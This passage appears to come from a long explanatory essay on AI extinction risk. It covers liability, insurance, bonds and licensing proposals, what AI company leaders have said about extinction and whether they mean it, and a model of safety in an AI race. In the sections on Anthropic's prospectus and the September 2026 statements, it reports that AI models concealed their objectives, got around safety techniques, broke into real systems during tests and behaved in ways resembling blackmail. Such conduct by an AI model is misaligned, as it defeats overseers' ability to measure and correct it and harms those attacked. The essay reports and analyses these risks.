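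The article estimates that investors would want a return of 10–14% a year. If five companies each paid about $10 million a year, the fund could hold $350 million to $500 million, enough to cover 35 to 50 deaths at $10 million each. The market might later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion. Investors would also need an agreed definition of a disaster. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* explains that nobody has found a suitable one, because an event that is easy to measure, such as a service outage, may not match the losses that follow.

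Investors would not demand extra interest for a risk of extinction, just as they have no financial reason to sell shares over it. The bonds could discourage developers from taking that risk only if the safety index measured it and the contract automatically raised the interest rate in response, in which case the extra interest would work like a tax.

### Permission before training

Prior approval doesn't require putting a price on the risk. A developer would have to show a regulator that a model is safe enough before training or releasing it. Van der Merwe and colleagues favor rules of this kind over liability if a government has to choose. One advantage is that the penalty is for breaking the rule, so a regulator can fine a company for training without a license, or prosecutors can charge its managers, before any harm occurs.

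A regulator who only approved releases would have had no say over the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, or over the unreleased model behind most of it. To prevent a similar accident with a more dangerous model, developers would also need permission for training and internal testing.

A regulator also has to recognize a dangerous model. The Institute for Law & AI points out that approval depends on policymakers identifying the right precautions early, which is hard in such a new field. Friedman adds that the technology may change faster than the rules. Companies may also gain too much influence over the agency that regulates them. Weil thinks juries would be better placed to judge precautions, because they would see how a system had failed. That is a good argument when people survive the accident, but it doesn't work for extinction, because no jury would be left to hear the case.

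Approval requires a less precise risk estimate than a fee does. A regulator that refuses any risk above one in a million doesn't need to know whether a model's risk is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, because it would refuse both. But once a company meets the standard, it has no further reason to reduce the risk, whereas a fee would reward it for doing so.

### Which incentives survive extinction

| Proposal | When the company pays | Does the incentive survive if the harm is extinction? |
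|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | After the harm | No |
| Punitive damages for near misses | After a smaller accident | Partly, if a smaller accident is likely to come first and the company can pay |
| Compulsory insurance with a state backstop | Premiums beforehand | No, because insurers never expect to pay for extinction |
| Shared residual liability | After a rival's disaster | No |
| Catastrophe bonds | Interest beforehand | No, unless the contract ties the interest to extinction risk |
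| Fee on risky training | Before training | Yes, if the estimate is roughly right |
| Prior approval | No payment for risk | Yes, if the regulator can recognize and stop dangerous training |

A government could combine these approaches, for example by requiring approval and fees for extinction risk and applying strict liability to smaller accidents. Weil warns that judges sometimes treat new safety rules as a replacement for the right to sue, so the law would have to state that victims keep that right.

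### The case against heavy liability

Heavy liability could stop companies from building things that would benefit people. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 billion, bring other people $50 billion in benefits such as better medicine, and cause $20 billion in expected harm. The public would be better off with the model. But if the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $10 billion and would cancel the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as a particular danger of strict liability.

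Weil replies that governments should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Excusing every developer from liability for part of the harm it causes is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps careless companies as much as careful ones. This is persuasive if governments pay the rewards, but if they only impose the liability, developers won't build some useful models.

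Courts would also have to guess the size of the risk. Weil answers that every safety policy depends on such a guess, including a decision to do nothing, and that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction. But random errors cancel out only if the company can pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $800 billion, and juries award nothing half the time and $1.6 trillion the other half. The average award is correct, but a company worth $1 trillion would pay only $500 billion on average. A legislature could reduce the guesswork by writing a formula into law, if researchers found one whose quantities juries could estimate.

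Some harms have no clear defendant. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a model. The model helps a foreign laboratory catch up, which leads a third company to rush out something dangerous. No court would hold the first company responsible, although it made the disaster more likely. Weil accepts that such cases may call for direct regulation.

Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. A developer that left the United States would probably still want American customers, so US courts and tax officials could reach its earnings there. They would have little power over a foreign laboratory with no US business. Weil suggests a treaty for countries, especially the United States and China, to enforce one another's court judgments, but says it may not be feasible. Fees and licensing rules have the same limit, and a model trained abroad that caused extinction would also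 kill people in the countries with strict rules.

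## What have the leaders of AI companies acknowledged?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all publicly described human extinction from AI as a risk worth preventing. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gave the best-known estimate, 25%, but it covers a much wider range of bad outcomes than extinction. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

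A regulator deciding whether to tax or forbid a training run would want to know what developers believe about the risk. The developers' exact words matter because someone can admit that extinction is possible without admitting that it is likely or that their own company might cause it.

### Musk and Altman before OpenAI

Elon Musk was running Tesla and SpaceX, and had invested in AI companies, when he began warning about AI in 2014. In August he tweeted that it could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. At an MIT conference on October 24, he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, saying "it's probably that", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. His best-remembered remark, which Kedmey (2014) put in the headline of *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, compared AI developers to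 characters in stories who call up a demon and feel sure they can control it.

In 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that it might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He also wrote that surviving its development "may not be possible".

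The "probably" in that sentence applies to the ranking of threats, not to how likely extinction is. Altman thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He also thought superhuman AI was "probably still somewhat far away".

Altman went further in an interview that June, saying that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes the remark, which sounds at least half like a joke. Taken literally, "most likely" means a probability above 50%, which is more than twice the figure Amodei later gave for a less severe outcome. Altman also said that if he were President Obama, he might spend $100 billion on AI safety research.

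Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015. Their early warnings were therefore about something that other people might build.

### The statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the task with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and two co-founders of Musk's xAI as signatories.

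The organizers kept the statement short because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. As a result, signers agreed only that the risk of extinction is above zero and deserves serious effort. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% could sign, as could someone who put it at 50%, and nobody had to say when extinction might happen or whose AI system might be responsible.

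The press release's headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". That is a stronger claim than the sentence the signers had endorsed, because it is about the size of the danger and they had agreed only about priorities.

### Amodei's 25% and his January essay

At a conference in Washington on September 17, 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

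Those two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that is merely mixed. This suggests that Amodei was dividing the possibilities roughly in two rather than reporting a careful forecast. He did not say how much of the 25% was extinction. If one in five of the really bad outcomes involved everyone dying, his probability of extinction would be

0.25 × 0.2 = 5%,

the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey. But any figure from zero to 25% would fit what he said.

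In January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were ready. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarizes the warning as a "real danger" of damage to civilization unless people act quickly and wisely. This warning is broader than extinction, because damage to civilization could be catastrophic without being permanent. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

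### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the AI industry. He had spent three years working on the early stages of training models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives".

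Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought every rival would be less responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

The next day Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly was an objection to the race itself, which he expected would lead companies to skip steps later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He is a good witness to what his colleagues believed, but he did not reveal any particular act of wrongdoing.

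### Hubinger and Marks agree

Unusually, Anthropic's own staff backed Coxon. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", with his personal estimate being over 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Newport reproduces the whole post in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

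The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) stresses that Hubinger wasn't giving a company forecast. Many serious researchers put the figure far lower. He also didn't quite confirm what Coxon had written, because Coxon referred to the end of the decade, while Hubinger's ten years run until 2036. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to about 4% by the end of 2030.

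Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years. He said researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behavior. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

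Marks also claimed that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He may know this from talking to colleagues, but outsiders can't confirm it from public statements, because the most senior people have been less specific than Hubinger.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's nonprofit board

Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. On September 9, the day after Coxon's post, he joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the safety committee, which has the final say over releasing new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026).

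He said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Jordan News adds that he thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano gave no probability, and his warning that "most people could die" after a loss of control allows for survivors. His statement still carries unusual weight because he made it while accepting a role in overseeing one of the companies he was criticizing.

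### Why Coxon's post spread

More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Within two days, a column in Fortune (2026) put the number of views at over 150 million.

Earlier warnings had drawn far less attention. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about one million views. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow AI development.

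Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference to the audience. Americans had turned against data centers in early 2026 because of electricity bills and other local costs, so many already distrusted AI companies when Coxon posted. Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

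Lichtenberg also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which the more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems and the more they repeat it. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right, or that Leike and Sharma were less credible.

People inside and outside the industry also interpreted the number differently. Axios points out that almost nobody would board a plane if Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Some readers thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, and others thought it was a marketing stunt before Anthropic's sale of shares.

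### Amodei and Altman in September 2026

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting AI to advance more slowly. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

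That is a clear admission about his own company's models, though it concerns incidents that people survived. Near the start of the essay, Amodei lists AI's main risks as loss of control, misuse and economic disruption, without mentioning extinction. He came closer to mentioning it on September 23, when he told the UN Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also told the Council that Anthropic believes it has the best record in the industry for preventing such risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

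At the same meeting, Altman warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." He said the other main danger was power concentrated in too few hands. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%.

Taken literally, that would rule out almost every frontier model, because no developer can show that the risk is zero. Altman's practical test was the weaker one that a company should not train a model unless it can make a strong case that the model will stay under human control. The 10% and 0.1% are other people's figures, and he did not give his own estimate.

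### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic published its share prospectus on October 26, 2026. Nolan reports that in it the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", acknowledged that this worry exists "within our organization", and admitted that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company also relies on those models for a growing share of its research, including safety research, so misaligned behavior could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.

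Unlike the earlier statements, this warning comes from a company writing about its own product in a legal document. Anthropic states on the cover of the same filing that its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

### What each statement concedes

| Statement | Is extinction possible? | Probability | Could the speaker's own company cause it? | Is there no adequate plan? |
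|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014 | Implied by "existential threat" | None | He was warning about others | Not addressed |
| Altman's blog post, 2015 | Yes | None | OpenAI did not exist yet | Survival "may not be possible" |
| Joint statement, 2023 | Yes | None | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Amodei, 2025 | Not addressed | 25%, for things going "really, really badly" | Not addressed | Not addressed |
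| Hubinger, September 2026 | Yes | Over 10% within a decade | Implied | Yes, for superintelligence |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "Most people could die" | None | Implied, since he includes OpenAI | Yes, on the industry's present course |
| Amodei's essay and UN speech, September 2026 | Implied by "a risk to humanity as a whole" | None | Yes, for smaller incidents | Partly, since safety work needs more time |
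| Altman's UN speech, September 2026 | Speaks of losing control | None | Not directly | Not addressed |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | Implied by "existential" | None | Yes | Partly, since measuring alignment may get harder |

Only Hubinger gives a probability for extinction itself. He and Christiano are the only ones who plainly say that current plans are inadequate, and neither runs a company. An investor also can't tell from the word "existential" whether Anthropic means the death of everyone.

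### How reports change the claims

Journalists and commentators have often made these statements stronger or weaker in retelling them.

| Speaker | What the speaker said | How someone else put it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Nolan: his probability that AI "destroys humanity" is between 10% and 25% |
| Marks | AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Nolan's quotation stops at "human extinction" |
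| Hubinger | Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to a plan | The Next Web: it is "not on a path to finding one" |
| Hubinger | Over 10% within a decade | Newport: a weapon that the companies "likely can't prevent from accidentally deploying" |
| Christiano | Loss of control, after which most people could die | Chivers: he backed a warning of "potential human extinction" |
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | Huamani: AI could "threaten human life" |

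Most of these changes make the claim more alarming, but Huamani's makes it milder. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) interprets Amodei's 25% broadly, including badly misused AI and threats to the systems that society depends on. This guess is probably closer to his meaning than "destroys humanity".

Hinton's often-repeated estimate of 10–20% has a similar problem. Axios calls it the chance that AI causes human extinction, while Lichtenberg calls it the odds of "catastrophe". If Lichtenberg is right, Hinton's range can be compared with Amodei's figure but not directly with Hubinger's.

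Comparing accurate figures can also be misleading. Hubinger's estimate is much more pessimistic than the 10% median in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, though Nolan describes the two as close. Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within ten years, while the survey question wasn't limited to extinction or to that period.

### Leaders who disagree or say less

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has put the chance of extinction below 0.01%, the lowest of the individual estimates from computer scientists mentioned earlier. Hubinger's estimate is at least 1,000 times higher. No leader from Meta had signed the 2023 statement when the Center for AI Safety released it. Not signing is weak evidence of someone's beliefs, since a person might accept the risk but dislike the wording or the comparison with nuclear war. Senior researchers at Meta signed the July 2026 letter, so the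 company's staff don't all share LeCun's view.

At Microsoft, Scott and the chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed in 2023, but the center's list of prominent signatories does not include the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Mustafa Suleyman, who later ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, signed as head of Inflection AI.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use, is also missing from that list. He and Amodei quarreled publicly in 2025 over regulation and motives. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that by August Amodei was complaining of an "outrageous lie". Their quarrel is weak evidence of how likely either of them thinks extinction is.

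In 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The two remarks are consistent if he expects people to deal with the danger in time.

Newport, a computer scientist outside the companies, gave the most detailed dissent after Hubinger's post. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are more uneven than company announcements suggest. He thinks the real danger comes from one narrow kind of agent, which has hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for days without supervision, and that companies could simply stop building it.

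This describes the July attack quite well, since OpenAI had removed its usual safeguards for the test. It explains Hubinger's meaning less convincingly. Newport assumes that Hubinger had such agents in mind, but Hubinger wrote about lacking a plan for superintelligence, which no company has built. Newport's doubts that language models can lead to superintelligence do address Hubinger's worry, but a ban on careless hacking agents would not address most of it.

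### How the leaders' positions have moved

Altman's tone softened and then hardened again. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence" and that the experience was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be" (AI News, 2025). In September 2026 he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". The 2025 remark was about how the change felt, so it did not withdraw his earlier warnings. But the outcome he describes has become less extreme, and the danger has come closer. In 2015 he wrote about AI killing everyone at some distant date, while at the UN he spoke of losing control of the future to systems that companies are training now.

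Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%, has become more resigned to it. In July 2025, after his company released Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that even if it did not, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

Amodei's views on policy have changed more than his risk estimate. He writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He gave his 25% estimate ten months before the attack on Hugging Face, and Nolan was still citing the estimate in October 2026.

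## Do the leaders mean it, and why do they build AI anyway?

Elon Musk and Sam Altman probably meant it when they first said that AI could end humanity, because neither had an AI company to promote at the time. It is harder to tell how much that belief guides what the leaders of AI companies do now. They say they build the technology because someone less careful would otherwise build it, because authoritarian states must not build it first, and because the benefits are enormous. Critics reply that every company in the race believes it is more careful than the others.

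### Four explanations for the warnings

A leader might warn about extinction because they believe the danger is real. They might also be advertising, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. They might want rules that their rivals would find harder to meet. Or their lawyers might want the danger on record so that investors can't later claim they weren't told.

| Explanation | What you would expect to see |
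|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Warnings before there is a product, in private as well as in public, and even when they are expensive |
| Advertising | Warnings that start with the product and come from everyone who sells AI |
| Rules against rivals | Support for rules the company already meets, and opposition to rules that would hurt it |
| Legal self-protection | Broad, conditional warnings in legal documents, and pressure on staff to say little elsewhere |

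Some critics suggested in 2023 that chief executives talk about extinction to distract people from present problems such as fake news (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*). More than one explanation can be true of the same person, since someone can believe a warning and also notice that it is good for business.

### Before there was a product

Musk warned about AI in 2014, and Altman did so in a blog post in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Dario Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, long before Anthropic was founded. None of them was promoting a chatbot or an AI company's stock offering at the time, so the early warnings are good evidence that they were sincere.

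These warnings are imperfect evidence that the leaders mean what they say. Three months after his blog post, Altman was trying to start his own AI project, and warning that the technology is dangerous in the wrong hands is a natural way to introduce such a project.

### Private emails and sworn testimony

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public several years of private correspondence, where people have less reason to perform. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while the staff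 earned startup-like pay.

That November, Altman suggested a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He also wanted the researchers' employment contracts to mention it, according to emails OpenAI published. He would have had little reason to want this in contracts if he thought the danger was only a sales pitch.

But Altman was writing to a possible backer who had already compared building AI to summoning a demon, so he had a motive to sound worried, even in private.

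In his emails, Musk worried about who would control AI, which is slightly different from worrying that nobody would. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people in all areas.

In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life. Musk dated the conversation to 2015 (Fortune, 2026). He had been warning publicly about AI since 2014, so the conversation can't have started his worry, though it may have persuaded him to act. The story also suited his case. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May (Tabios, 2026).

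At the same trial, Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati now runs a competing company, but she was speaking under oath. If she is right, Altman was willing to get around the kind of check he had proposed in 2015. That would be stronger evidence about how he acted on his belief in the risk than about whether he held it.

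### What the warnings have cost

Economists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. A ten-year guarantee on a washing machine is a costly signal, because it costs the manufacturer much more if its machines break than if they last. That makes it better evidence of reliability than the word "reliable" on the box. An expensive signal is informative only if sending it is a worse deal for someone who is pretending.

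Anthropic's dispute with the US government has required more sacrifice than signing one sentence about extinction, which required almost none. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

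This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money and political favor for a principle. It is much weaker evidence that they mean what they say about extinction, since the dispute was over surveillance and weapons.

A company may also regain some of what it loses by refusing. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If so, a refusal that looks like a sacrifice may also help the company recruit, and an insincere leader might make it for that reason. He also says the company has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up.

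Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic has dropped a pledge to halt development if it can't control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the commentator Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since it didn't make him delay selling shares. He doesn't extend the same trust to Altman or Musk.

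The people who have given up the most to warn about AI are those who left the companies building it. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic. Their sincerity is hard to doubt, but it isn't evidence that the executives who stayed are sincere.

### Companies that play the danger down

The companies with the most to sell have mostly played down the risk of extinction, which counts against the idea that talking about it sells AI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told The New Yorker that AI was no different from how microwaves work, and his company's market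 value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

Google is a partial exception, because Hassabis signed the 2023 statement and Sundar Pichai has called the underlying risk high.

This record counts against the idea that warning of doom is good advertising for everyone in AI. It doesn't rule out the narrower claim that such warnings help a young company that needs attention and investors, while an established one has more to lose from frightened customers and new laws. Altman's statements fit this narrower claim quite well. On a podcast in 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", as quoted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*. By that November, when OpenAI was far richer, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. But he may also have been sincere, and later either come under commercial pressure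 to sound cheerful or become more hopeful.

The evidence for the regulatory explanation is also mixed. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would force rivals to adopt testing and auditing that it already does. But a sincere leader would also start with his own company, so this doesn't show which motive he has. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules. Their opposition is odd whether their leaders had been warning about AI to bring about regulation or because they were afraid of it.

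### Two readings of Anthropic's prospectus

Legal self-protection should be easiest to see in a share prospectus. Six weeks before Anthropic filed, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how lawyers would word the danger, and tried drafting the risk factor itself.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the company's filing "unusually candid". Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into real systems during tests, and that its models had shown behavior resembling blackmail. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages.

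Mowshowitz read the same prospectus and concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger. He argues that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

Both can be right, because the page count includes every kind of risk, from computing contracts to the loss of key staff. Length is also a poor measure of candor about extinction. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, for example, used 50,400 words to describe its own risks. Risk factors describe threats to the value of a company's shares. When Anthropic warns that its models may improve faster than its safety measures, it lists safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation and business as the consequences.

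We would expect lawyers to word the extinction risk vaguely and to disclose the break-ins specifically, since the break-ins had already happened. So the prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Legal caution can't explain why Hubinger posted his estimate seven weeks before the filing, because few securities lawyers would have advised it.

### How much a warning should change your mind

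Call a leader sincere if they really think extinction is a serious possibility. Suppose sincere leaders warn the public 80% of the time, and insincere ones, who have other motives, do so 30% of the time. Bayes' rule says that when a leader warns,

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (0.8 ÷ 0.3) ≈ odds before × 2.7.

If you began at 50%, the odds were 1 to 1. They are now 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 73%.

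A costly act is stronger evidence of sincerity. Suppose 40% of sincere leaders would give up a huge contract over safety, but only 5% of insincere ones would. If a leader does so, the odds that they are sincere rise by a factor of 8, even though most sincere leaders wouldn't do it.

| Your belief in the leader's sincerity beforehand | After a warning | After a costly act instead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
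| 50% | 73% | 89% |
| 80% | 91% | 97% |

The percentages are invented. People who disagree about the leaders often disagree about the 30%, the chance that a leader who doesn't believe in the risk would warn about it anyway. Someone who thinks warnings of doom are excellent marketing might put that chance at 80%, and then a warning would give them no evidence that the leader is sincere.

Multiplying by 2.7 for every speech would also be a mistake. Ten warnings would raise the odds by a factor of about 18,000, which is absurd. A leader who has warned once will probably warn again whatever they believe, if only to be consistent.

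### Sincere people can be wrong

Leaders' sincerity matters to the rest of us mainly if sincere leaders tend to be right. People who worry about AI are drawn to companies that say they worry about it, so many leaders would believe in the danger whether the true risk was high or low. Suppose 70% of them would believe in it if the risk were high, and 50% if it were low. Learning for certain that a leader sincerely believes in the danger would then multiply the odds of a high risk by only 1.4.

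A warning alone is even weaker evidence of danger. With the figures from the last example, leaders would warn 65% of the time if the risk were high (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 55% of the time if it were low (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3). A warning therefore raises the odds that the risk is high by a factor of about 1.2. It should barely change your view of the danger, even though it should make you much more confident in the speaker's honesty.

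Inside knowledge could raise that factor. The early warnings are the weakest evidence of danger, even though they are the best evidence of sincerity, because they came before the leaders had such knowledge. In 2015, Altman had no advanced model to examine and had read the same arguments as everyone else.

Executives now see models months before the public does, and they see records of how those models behaved in tests. That should make them better judges of whether current methods work. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) draws on similar experience. He writes that humanity may not survive the arrival of superintelligence, and suspects that Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. But no superintelligence exists yet, so nobody has inside knowledge of one.

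Insiders may also be biased toward optimism. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe his life's work was harmless. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, calls this motivated reasoning. An executive with billions of dollars in shares has a stronger motive to reason this way than a professor does.

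### "Someone else would build it"

Altman's 2015 email contains the simplest reason for building a technology you fear, which is that if AI is coming anyway, the only choice left is who builds it. Hinton gave a similar reason in 2023 for not signing a letter that called for a pause, saying that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't.

The problem with this argument is that any company can use it. Altman used it to start a competitor to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI and started another. Each could truthfully say that the race would go on without them, but by joining it, they made it more likely to go on without the next company too. Bengio says every American company claims to be the only one that would use AI morally, and he rejects the claim.

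*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

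A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable anyone is. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

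s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%.

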